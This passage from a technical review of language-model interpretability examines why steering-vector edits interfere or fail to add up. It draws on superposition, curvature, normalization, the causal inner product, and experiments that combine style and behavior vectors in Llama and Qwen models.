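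Suppose that 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and that the biases remove any reading below 0.3. The active features' overlaps with an inactive feature typically add up to a reading of about 0.16 in size, and about 2.7% of inactive features pass the threshold by accident. Three more edits of strength 1 raise that share only to 2.9%. But variance grows with the square of strength, so one edit of strength 10 adds as much noise as 100 ordinary features. One such edit raises the share to about 9%, and three raise it to about 17%. Because a steering vector stays the same from token to token, it also pushes the same wrong features each time. The strength of real steering vectors on this scale depends on their length relative to the model's own features, which is hard to know without knowing the features.

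The number of features a network can actually use also grows much more slowly than the number of nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. It implies that the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to

n·p·ln(1/p)

For a fixed p, the number of usable features therefore grows linearly with the number of dimensions, not exponentially. If we ignore the unknown constant, the formula gives about 22 features per dimension when each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time.

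Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometric arrangements would. Real features differ in frequency and importance and are often correlated, so a language model probably doesn't arrange them in shapes as regular as a pentagon.

A more basic limit of the toy model is that it stores features linearly and applies a single nonlinear step at the end. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find two steering vectors for a language model that each produced their own target behavior, but whose sum produced an unrelated one. That resembles switching on A and C and getting B. But Hewitt also found a single direction that produced four different behaviors at four different strengths. The pentagon with zero bias can't do this, because strengthening an edit multiplies every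 reading by the same factor. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are among vectors made in the usual way.

### Robustness training

Superposition also makes a network easier to attack. The recovered value of each feature depends slightly on many other features, through overlaps of size ε. An attacker can make a small change to each of those other features, choosing its direction so that all the changes push the recovered value the same way. This is a kind of worst-case combined edit. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

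Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studies why in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarially trained networks represented fewer features than ordinary ones at every sparsity tested. The features they kept tended to have a total overlap with the others close to −1, the value for a feature with one partner pointing in exactly the opposite direction.

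Elimadi then made 30 of the features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity, even where an ordinary network kept all 100. The set-up made this result likely. An attack could be up to a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features supply most of that length. By a rough calculation, that limit is at least 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attack could overwrite any weak feature.

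If the effect carries over to language models, adversarial training would leave fewer features for an edit to disturb by accident, but it would not make every pair of edits safer. Two features that point in opposite directions along the same dimension cancel completely when both are active at equal strength, and the networks in these experiments arranged features in roughly this way.

### Superposition of circuits in the weights

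A network also has to fit its computations into a limited number of weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) define *circuit superposition* as the case where subnetworks that do different jobs share weights or, more generally, correspond to non-orthogonal directions in the space of all weights. Their method looks for a set of directions in this space such that, for any one input, changing the weights along just a few of them accounts for most of the possible change in the output.

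Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on a toy model with five features in two dimensions and recovered five subnetworks, one per feature. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the output for inputs where its feature was active, with a small effect on inputs whose features overlapped with it. A large enough move could switch off the feature's computation entirely. The subnetworks did not account for 19% of the signal they were meant to reconstruct, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference when several features are active in the same input.

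Chrisman and colleagues also point out that this toy model has feature superposition but no circuit superposition, because each weight serves only one feature. Weight edits for different features are therefore exactly orthogonal, even though the features' directions in the activations overlap, with cosines as low as −0.81 in a regular pentagon. The features still interfere when both are active. Chrisman and colleagues then built toy models whose circuits do share weights, because they think real networks are very unlikely to keep their circuits fully separate.

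Interference between computations can also be stronger in one direction than the other, which a cosine can't show. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of more features than they had neurons. (A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function such as the ReLU.) In one recurring pattern, a neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −½ and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. A value of 1 on feature one adds 1 to its own output and 4 to feature two's. A value of −1 on feature two adds 1 to its own output and 0.25 to feature one's. Another neuron suppresses feature two's output whenever the large unwanted signal would appear. The arrangement works when one feature is active at a time, but it can suppress feature two's output when both are active.

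### How mixed are the neurons of real models?

Elhage and colleagues' main evidence that real networks use superposition was that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In language models, "neurons" here refers to those in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers seemed to represent many features through combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had neurons apparently dedicated to one feature each, such as whether the text is Python code.

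In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are considerably less mixed than the standard view holds. They report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to split activations into simpler parts.

Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In one famous example, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover this example, now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and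 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases. In the study's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

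Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't settle whether edits overlap. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are exactly orthogonal, so edits along them would not overlap.

Conversely, neurons that each represent one feature can still write overlapping vectors. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Those vectors can't all be orthogonal, whatever the neurons represent. But the unavoidable overlap is small. The root-mean-square cosine between N unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((N/d − 1)/(N − 1)), which is 0.013 here, slightly less than for random vectors.

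If Cammarata is right, the main benefit would be that researchers could choose and check edits more easily. They could build an edit from neurons with known functions, or look up which neurons a steering vector affects, and so avoid some side effects. Cammarata's point about the car feature also suggests that an overlap may be harmless if no later part of the network uses it. But studying neurons one at a time doesn't show what happens when two strong edits push the network into a state it rarely enters.

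Shone and Dunlap's result bears more directly on edits, because it concerns the vectors that neurons write. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they find that steering with those vectors works about as well as trained methods. This would give researchers a supply of edit directions with known meanings, and the stability across layers would make it easier to choose where to apply them. The 1% figure, however, describes neurons firing during the model's normal operation and doesn't measure how two output vectors interact when a researcher adds them together.

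The dispute also leaves the sparsity condition in place, and some of the new evidence supports it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Few neurons matter at any one time, and under that condition overlapping directions cause little interference.

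inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models are also wider and have more layers, so the higher count doesn't by itself mean more interference. For edits, the relevant quantity is how much is active at one layer relative to the number of dimensions there.

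Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its vector only when the context makes it fire. An ordinary steering vector has no gate, so even one built from a clean neuron is added on tokens where that neuron would not fire.

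## Why can two orthogonal edits still affect each other?

In the pentagon, edits interfered because their directions overlapped. Exactly orthogonal edits don't overlap, but they can still affect each other because a model's output depends on what later layers do with the activation, and we can't infer that from the angle between the edits.

### An edit and the other behavior's gradient

Let L_A be a loss that measures behavior A, with lower values being better. Its gradient g_A is a vector that lists how fast the loss rises as each entry of the activation (or of the weights) increases. For a small edit v,

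L_A(v) − L_A(0) ≈ g_A·v

The side effect of v on behavior A therefore depends on the lengths of v and g_A and the angle between them. The formula doesn't include u, the edit designed for behavior A.

This explains the earlier example from Ji and colleagues, in which two orthogonal edits each raise the loss on the other's task. In that example, g_A = (−1, 2), u = (e, 0) and v = (0, e), so u lowers the loss on task A by e and v raises it by 2e, however small e is.

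If each edit were an exact gradient step, the angle between the edits would determine whether they affect each other. With u = −g_A, the side effect g_A·v equals −u·v, which is zero when u and v are orthogonal. But in the example, the steepest way to improve A is along (1, −2), and u has a cosine of only 0.45 with that direction. The steepest way to improve the other task is along (−2, 1). These two steepest directions have a cosine of −0.8, so the tasks conflict strongly even though the edits are orthogonal.

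Steering vectors also differ from gradient steps. Averaging differences between examples finds how activations differ when a trait is present, while the gradient describes which changes to the activation would alter the output. These directions can be far apart, and then small cosines matter. Suppose u has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction that most increases behavior A, and v, which has the same length, has a cosine of 0.03 with the direction that most decreases it. Both cosines are close to zero, but v undoes 30% of u's effect on A.

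The gradient also changes from prompt to prompt, while a steering vector stays the same. If g_A is (−1, 2) on half the prompts and (−1, −2) on the other half, then v makes behavior A worse by 2e on one half of the prompts and better by 2e on the other. The average side effect is zero, so an average score would not show these changes.

A similar point holds for single features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives each feature two vectors. The activation contains a feature's *representation vector* when that feature is present, and the dot product of the activation with the feature's *probe vector* recovers the feature's value. If feature j is present with strength 1, it adds b_i·a_j to the reading of feature i, where b_i is the probe vector of i and a_j is the representation vector of j. Accurate reading therefore requires each probe vector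 to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can be at almost any angle to each other.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still recover both features perfectly. The "cat" probe, for example, gives 1 on the "cat" vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the "happy" vector. Features with orthogonal representation vectors can also interfere. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a later layer reads "cat" with the probe (1, 0.5), every unit of "happy" adds half a unit to the reading of "cat". When researchers steer, they choose what to add to the activation, but the trained weights determine how later layers read it, so comparing only the steering vectors doesn't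 account for this second factor.

Separate probe vectors are of limited help when many features are active at once. If k features are active and their overlaps with a probe all have the same sign, each overlap must stay below about 1/k of the total allowable error. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed to read features linearly grows roughly as k², even with the best probes. For a nonlinear decoder, the number grows roughly in proportion to k. Ten times as many active features therefore require about a hundred times as many dimensions for linear reading. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe reduces that requirement only slightly.

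### Curvature

The gradient formula treats the loss as a flat slope. When the slope itself changes as the model moves, one edit can alter how much the other one does. The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes these changes, and the leading part of the interaction between two edits is

I_A(u, v) ≈ uᵀHv

Suppose the loss is L = xy and we start from (0, 0) with the orthogonal edits u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Either edit alone leaves the loss at 0, so testing them separately would not reveal that together they raise it to 1. The Hessian H of this loss has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it, so the interaction term uᵀHv equals 1, which accounts for the whole increase.

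The diagonal entries can also produce an interaction if the edits don't line up with the axes. Suppose the loss is 5x², which curves along x and is flat along y. The edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and each raises the loss by 5. Their sum is (2, 0), which raises it by 20, so the interaction is 10. If the loss were 5x² + 5y² instead, each edit would raise it by 10 and both together by 20, with no interaction. Orthogonality rules out this kind of interaction for every pair of edits only when the loss curves equally in all directions. This condition describes language models poorly, because their predictions are far more sensitive to some directions in the activations than to others.

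Interactions from curvature also scale differently from side effects. Halving the strength of both edits halves the gradient effects but cuts the leading interaction to a quarter. Reducing the strengths can therefore help identify the cause of a conflict. A conflict that shrinks much faster than the edits' benefits is probably an interaction, while one that shrinks in proportion to them is a conflict with the gradient, which weaker edits won't resolve.

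For smooth losses, Ji and colleagues show that the interaction exactly equals the average of uᵀHv over the parallelogram whose corners are the original model, the model with u, the model with v and the model with both. If K is the largest curvature in that region, the interaction is at most K·|u|·|v|, where |u| and |v| are the edits' lengths. Applying both edits is therefore guaranteed to improve a task if their separate effects on it add up to an improvement of at least μ and K·|u|·|v| is less than μ. Checking this condition requires knowing each edit's effect on every task, but not the angle between the edits. Ji and colleagues have not established values of K or μ for the language models they tested.

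Averaging over the whole parallelogram matters because the Hessian at the starting point can be misleading. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) outputs 0 everywhere near the origin, so its Hessian there is zero. Adding u = (1, 0) or v = (0, 1) alone leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 0.5.

Transformers also contain components that multiply activations together, which makes mixed terms hard to avoid. Leaving aside normalization and position, an attention head computes how strongly one token should attend to another as

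xᵀMy

where x and y are the activations at the two tokens and M combines the head's query and key weights. Steering usually adds the same vectors at many tokens. Adding u and v to both x and y puts the terms uᵀMv + vᵀMu into the score, and these terms occur only when both edits are present. Training gives M whatever entries help prediction. If M has a 2 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, then the orthogonal edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) together add 2 to the score beyond their separate effects.

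### Normalization

Most language models normalize the activation before each attention or MLP block. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If we ignore those constants, every block receives a vector of the same length. An edit that makes the activation longer therefore makes everything else in it smaller after normalization.

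If the original activation has length 1 and we add k edits of length ½ that are orthogonal to it and to each other, the new length is √(1 + k/4) by Pythagoras's theorem. Normalizing back to length 1 then multiplies the original activation's contribution by 1/√(1 + k/4).

| Number of edits | Length before normalizing | Original content after | Each edit after | Each edit, compared with acting alone |
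|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 60% |

With ten edits, the block receives the original content at roughly half strength, even though every cosine in the example is exactly zero. That content includes everything the model has computed from the prompt so far. Panickssery and colleagues found that strong steering makes free-form text worse, and this weakening may partly explain why.

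The loss of original content comes mostly from the edits' separate side effects adding up. One edit reduces original content by 0.106, so two would reduce it by 0.211 if their effects simply added. The measured reduction is 0.184, slightly less. The edits also weaken each other, which is purely an interaction. The second edit alone has no effect on the reading of the first, but when both are applied, that reading falls from 0.45 to 0.41.

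Scaling the edited activation back to its original length doesn't reduce the edits' effect on the next block's input, since normalization would have removed the extra length anyway. The effect depends on the size of the edits relative to the rest of the activation. The residual stream tends to get longer from layer to layer, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes, so a vector of a given length is a weaker edit in a late layer than in an early one. Steering strengths are therefore hard to compare when reports omit the length of the activations.

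### When a change of coordinates changes the angle

The change of coordinates described earlier altered the angles between a model's token vectors without altering its outputs. A similar change is possible inside an attention head, which compares queries with keys by taking their dot products. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If we divide the second entry of every key by 10 and multiply the second entry of every query by 10, every query-key dot product stays the same. But the two keys are now (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine is 0.98.

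Any invertible matrix can play this role in ordinary attention. Rotary position encoding, which many models use to represent token order, restricts the choice but doesn't eliminate it. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cosines between keys or between queries can therefore differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. The paper gives the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs.

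Angles are more stable in the residual stream, where researchers usually add steering vectors. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't affect the stream. Normalization also rules out most ways of stretching it, because stretching some directions more than others would change the activations' relative lengths. The whole stream can still be rotated, but that preserves every angle. The cosine between two steering vectors in the residual stream is therefore fairly well defined for a trained model, although a second training run could produce a different value.

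Even when the angle between two edits is well defined, it can be the wrong thing to measure, because it depends on the choice of coordinates and the edits' effects do not. If a change of coordinates turns every edit v into Bv, the gradient g becomes B⁻ᵀg, so g·v stays the same, as does the interaction term uᵀHv. The dot product u·v generally changes. In the example with g_A = (−1, 2), let B leave (1, 0) unchanged and send (0, 1) to (1, 1). The edits become (e, 0) and (e, e), which are 45° apart, and the gradient becomes (−1, 3). The harm from v is still −e + 3e = 2e.

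### The causal inner product

If the ordinary dot product is the wrong measure, a better one may exist. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) look for an inner product under which causally separable concepts, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal.

Park and colleagues represent each concept with one vector in the space of tokens and another in the space of contexts. The token vector for gender is the direction that "queen" minus "king" shares with similar pairs, and it measures the concept. Adding the context vector to the model's final activation changes the concept. They prove that a concept's context vector has a dot product of zero with the token vector of every concept separable from it. An inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal therefore lets researchers compute the context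 vector from the token vector.

Finding such an inner product directly would require the vectors of a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is unrelated to its value on a separable one. This leads to a family of possible inner products, of which they use the simplest:

⟨γ, γ'⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ'

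Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. The family has as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and the paper gives no principle for preferring this member.

Suppose token vectors have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the axes are uncorrelated. Let two concepts have the token vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0. Multiplying (2, 1) by the inverse covariance gives the context vector (0.5, 1). Adding this vector to a context raises the first concept's log-odds by 2 and doesn't change the second's. Adding (2, 1) itself would raise the first concept's log-odds by 5 and the second's by 3.

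The covariance also determines whether readings along orthogonal directions are correlated. With these variances, readings along the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a correlation of 0.6. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove more generally that a linear classifier's predictions can depend on a concept even when the classifier is orthogonal to the concept's direction.

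Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Under their inner product, most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the larger inner products were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or language pairs. Adding the context vector for gender raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely affected the odds of "King" over "king". After "Long live the", a strong enough edit made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

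At the last layer, the log-odds between two tokens are a linear function of the context vector, so the test with "King" measures the same near-orthogonality as the inner products do, for one pair of words. It is still direct evidence about the output. But researchers usually steer at middle layers, and Park and colleagues leave open how their inner product would apply there.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more serious problem in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Multiplying by the inverse covariance is a form of *whitening*, which spreads a set of vectors as evenly as possible over all directions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but in a high-dimensional space the whitened vectors are still nearly orthogonal.

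Golechha and colleagues tested this by rerunning the code from a follow-up paper by Park and others, which studied hierarchies of concepts in Gemma 2B. The vectors for joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The vectors for categories of random, unrelated objects were also nearly orthogonal. The same patterns appeared when they replaced the model's token vectors with random, untrained ones. Orthogonality under the causal inner product is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which compares 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds them largely separable under this inner product.

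The method also requires a concept that changes a single output token, so it isn't clear how to apply it to traits like sycophancy or truthfulness. And no inner product could guarantee that two edits won't interact on any behavior, because each behavior has its own Hessian H. The interaction between edits u and v vanishes to leading order when uᵀHv = 0, which is a kind of orthogonality. Two edits can meet this condition for accuracy and be far from meeting it for tone.

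### Why training might separate independent concepts

In practice, the ordinary dot product works better than you might expect from these arguments. Unrelated concepts tend to have nearly orthogonal token vectors even without whitening. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*.

In their simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token, and a context settles some of those concepts while leaving others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. Let Δ be the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". In a context with vector f, the log-odds between these two words are f·Δ. Now suppose that extra information about an unrelated concept changes the context vector to f'. The odds of "queen" over "king" should stay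 the same, so a model that has learned the right probabilities must have

(f' − f)·Δ = 0

Accurate prediction alone therefore makes the context vector of one concept orthogonal to the token vector of an independent concept. This condition, which Garg and colleagues place on representation and probe vectors, is the one that prevents side effects.

Two *token* vectors are also orthogonal only if each concept's context vector and token vector point the same way. Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent tends to align them. When the context determines a concept, the model has to make the wrong tokens extremely unlikely, which requires a large dot product between the concept's two vectors. Gradient descent increases that dot product partly by turning the vectors toward each other. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's two vectors was between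 0.97 and 0.99. In LLaMA-2, context and token vectors for the same concept were closer to each other than those for different concepts, but their cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

This gives the ordinary dot product some justification, at least at the output layer, but a right angle still isn't a reliable sign of independence. In the simulations, given enough dimensions, token vectors were nearly orthogonal even for concepts that depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because training makes the vectors long. The dot product between the vectors for two different concepts has to stay moderate, so dividing it by two large lengths gives a small cosine.

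An edit's effect depends on the dot product. If a context vector and a token vector are each 10 units long and have a cosine of 0.05, their dot product is 5, which is enough to multiply the odds of one word over another by about 150.

### Orthogonal directions in later layers

Few researchers have followed pairs of orthogonal directions through a model's layers. Wollschläger and colleagues did so by ablating (removing) one direction at a time. Ablating a direction at one layer doesn't change the activation's dot product with an orthogonal direction at that layer. But they found that ablating either of two orthogonal directions for the same behavior changed the other's expression in later layers.

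This finding led them to the test of representational independence described earlier. In symbols, two directions λ and μ pass it if, at every layer examined,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Here x is the normal activation at that layer, and x₋μ is the activation when the model runs with μ ablated at that layer and all earlier ones.

Real directions can satisfy these equations only approximately. Ablating μ shortens the activation, and a cosine divides by length. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with μ, ablating μ makes its cosine with every direction orthogonal to μ about 5% larger before any later layer has acted. Normalization produces the same coupling. Wollschläger and colleagues look for directions that nearly satisfy the equations by adding the squared change in each cosine, averaged over layers, to the training loss as a penalty.

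The test result also depends on the prompts. Two directions could be independent on one kind of text and affect each other on another, for the same reason that gradients differ between prompts.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

Orthogonal edits can also have the same effect. A researcher started with a steering vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, answer in code when added at layer 8. The researcher then used gradient descent to find a different vector that would produce the same activations at layer 16, and after each step removed any component along the vectors already found. Repeating this gave more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made the model write code. Most produced Python, and some produced other languages.

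Another researcher then steered the model with each of these vectors on a new prompt and compared the activations at layer 16. The steered activations had high cosine similarity with one another, whereas activations steered with random vectors did not. The layers in between had turned orthogonal inputs into similar outputs. Some similarity was expected, since the search had selected vectors for their effect at layer 16, but the result on the new prompt shows that the similarity extends beyond the text used in the search.

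One explanation is that the model has a single direction for code and each vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors align equally with the code direction, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that cosine, the original vector, which had a length of 7, has a component of only 0.25 along the code direction, while a later vector with a length of about 20 has a component of about 0.71.

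This explanation fits the observation that the later vectors stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7. It also implies that the original vector pointed mostly elsewhere, since a vector orthogonal to the code direction would have no component along it. If the explanation is right, a vector of length 0.71 pointing exactly along the code direction should make the model write code.

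Averaging the vectors is a stronger test of this explanation, and the results count against it. If each of 20 vectors pushes 0.71 units along a shared direction, their average does too, so it should have worked as well as any one of them. But the average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code, and the average of the first two did so only sometimes. When the researcher scaled the averages back up to roughly the length of a single vector, they produced code again.

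Length thus seems to matter in a way that a single shared direction can't explain. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 20/√20, or about 4.5, which is below the length at which the individual vectors stopped working. Layers 9 to 16 may respond to the squared length of an edit within a large subspace, so that almost any sufficiently long vector in that subspace has the same effect. That would explain the results with both kinds of average, but not how well the original vector works at length 7. An easy test would be to reverse the sign of a coding vector, which should still produce code if the layers respond to squared length, but not if the effect comes from a single shared direction.

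## Do steering vectors add up when several are applied together?

Steering vectors usually work less well together than separately. In most published tests, adding a second vector weakens each trait, and with three or four vectors the traits barely show or the text becomes incoherent. Some pairs do combine well. Some of the failures also involved vectors that were too strong, too weak or ineffective even alone, which are separate problems from any interaction between edits.

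### From one vector to five

Combining traits was one of the early hopes for steering. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. There may be no prompt that gets eloquent mathematics out of this model, because nothing in its training data was both, but steering might activate both abilities at once. But their main experiments apply only one vector at a time. They were surprised that forward passes can "compose", by which they mean that a vector made from two prompts still works when added to the activations for a third. They also found that a vector that made GPT-2 XL write about weddings barely changed its answers to factual questions.

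Zou and colleagues tried to extract directions for truthfulness, morality, emotion, lying and power-seeking, among others, which gave researchers many more candidates to combine. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of combinations in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviors: myopia (preferring a smaller reward sooner), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. For each behavior, they extracted a vector from about 500 two-choice questions and searched for the strength that changed the model's answers most. They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, varying whether they summed or averaged the vectors, whether they used the tuned strengths, and whether they added or subtracted the result.

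Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly changed, and adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration instead of more. Some versions made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

Injecting each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when each was steered alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. At strengths of +1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

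However, this comparison gave separate layers an advantage, because Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths with separate layers but only the eight fixed versions at layer 15. Taking the mean of five vectors also cuts each one to a fifth of its strength. The residual stream carries earlier additions forward, so all five vectors were largely present by layer 15 in both set-ups.

The sycophancy vector had almost no effect even when applied alone. When van der Weij and colleagues subtracted the five vectors at their tuned strengths, sycophancy had a coefficient of 5, more than the other four combined (4.5). So a vector that did nothing useful may have caused much of the disturbance.

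### Thirty-six writing preferences

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested many more vectors, for stylistic preferences such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points. The preferences came from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit particular users. Following Anthropic's work on persona vectors, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answer questions with and without each style, and used the difference in average activations as the style's vector. Another language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for style and for coherence. For each vector, they looked for the layer (16 or 20) and strength that gave the strongest style while keeping coherence at 75 or above.

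They then combined pairs of vectors in four ways:

- *Different layers* applies each vector at its own layer and full tuned strength.
- *Orthogonalized* removes one vector's overlap with the other and adds both at full strength.
- *Tuned mean* averages the two tuned vectors, which halves the strength of each.
- *Unit norm* gives the vectors equal length, averages them and applies the result at a fixed strength.

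| Method | Qwen: style score (loss) | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style score (loss) | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

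The losses are relative to the same styles steered one at a time, which scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. Every method lost at least 15 points per style. The top three rows are similar partly because they share some data. When two vectors have different tuned layers, *orthogonalized* and *tuned mean* are the same as *different layers*.

Strength probably explains a good part of these losses. Each vector had already been tuned to about the highest strength that coherence allowed, so two at full strength were likely to push the model too far. *Unit norm* has the opposite problem of applying each vector too weakly. Subbiah and colleagues set its strength to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, so with two vectors, each gets about one average length, or a coefficient of about 1. That is at the low end of the range they had searched for single vectors.

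Each additional vector weakens the others further under *unit norm*. With four vectors, each gets half an average length. The combined edit also shrinks, because the mean of n orthogonal unit vectors has length 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.5 for four. This would explain why, as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors, the text became more coherent but the styles faded.

On PLUME's summaries and emails, style scores fell with every method as more vectors were applied together. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Some vectors were already weak on these tasks when applied alone, because they came from answers to everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. This weakness lowers the scores overall, but it doesn't explain why they fell as vectors were added.

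### Testing each vector alone

The 36 vectors varied a lot in how well they worked alone. Those for bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective in both models, while those for rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the ten least effective. The emoji vector worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama. If combining the rhyme and screenplay vectors produced neither style, that would be little evidence that they interfere, because both are weak alone.

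*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits by testing each vector alone at increasing strength and scoring the results from 0 to 100. A trait is "natural" if the model scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds at most 10 points. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points, and "intractable" if the method gives no usable signal. When vectors are combined, natural traits would tend to look like successes and intractable ones like failures, even if the vectors had no effect on each other.

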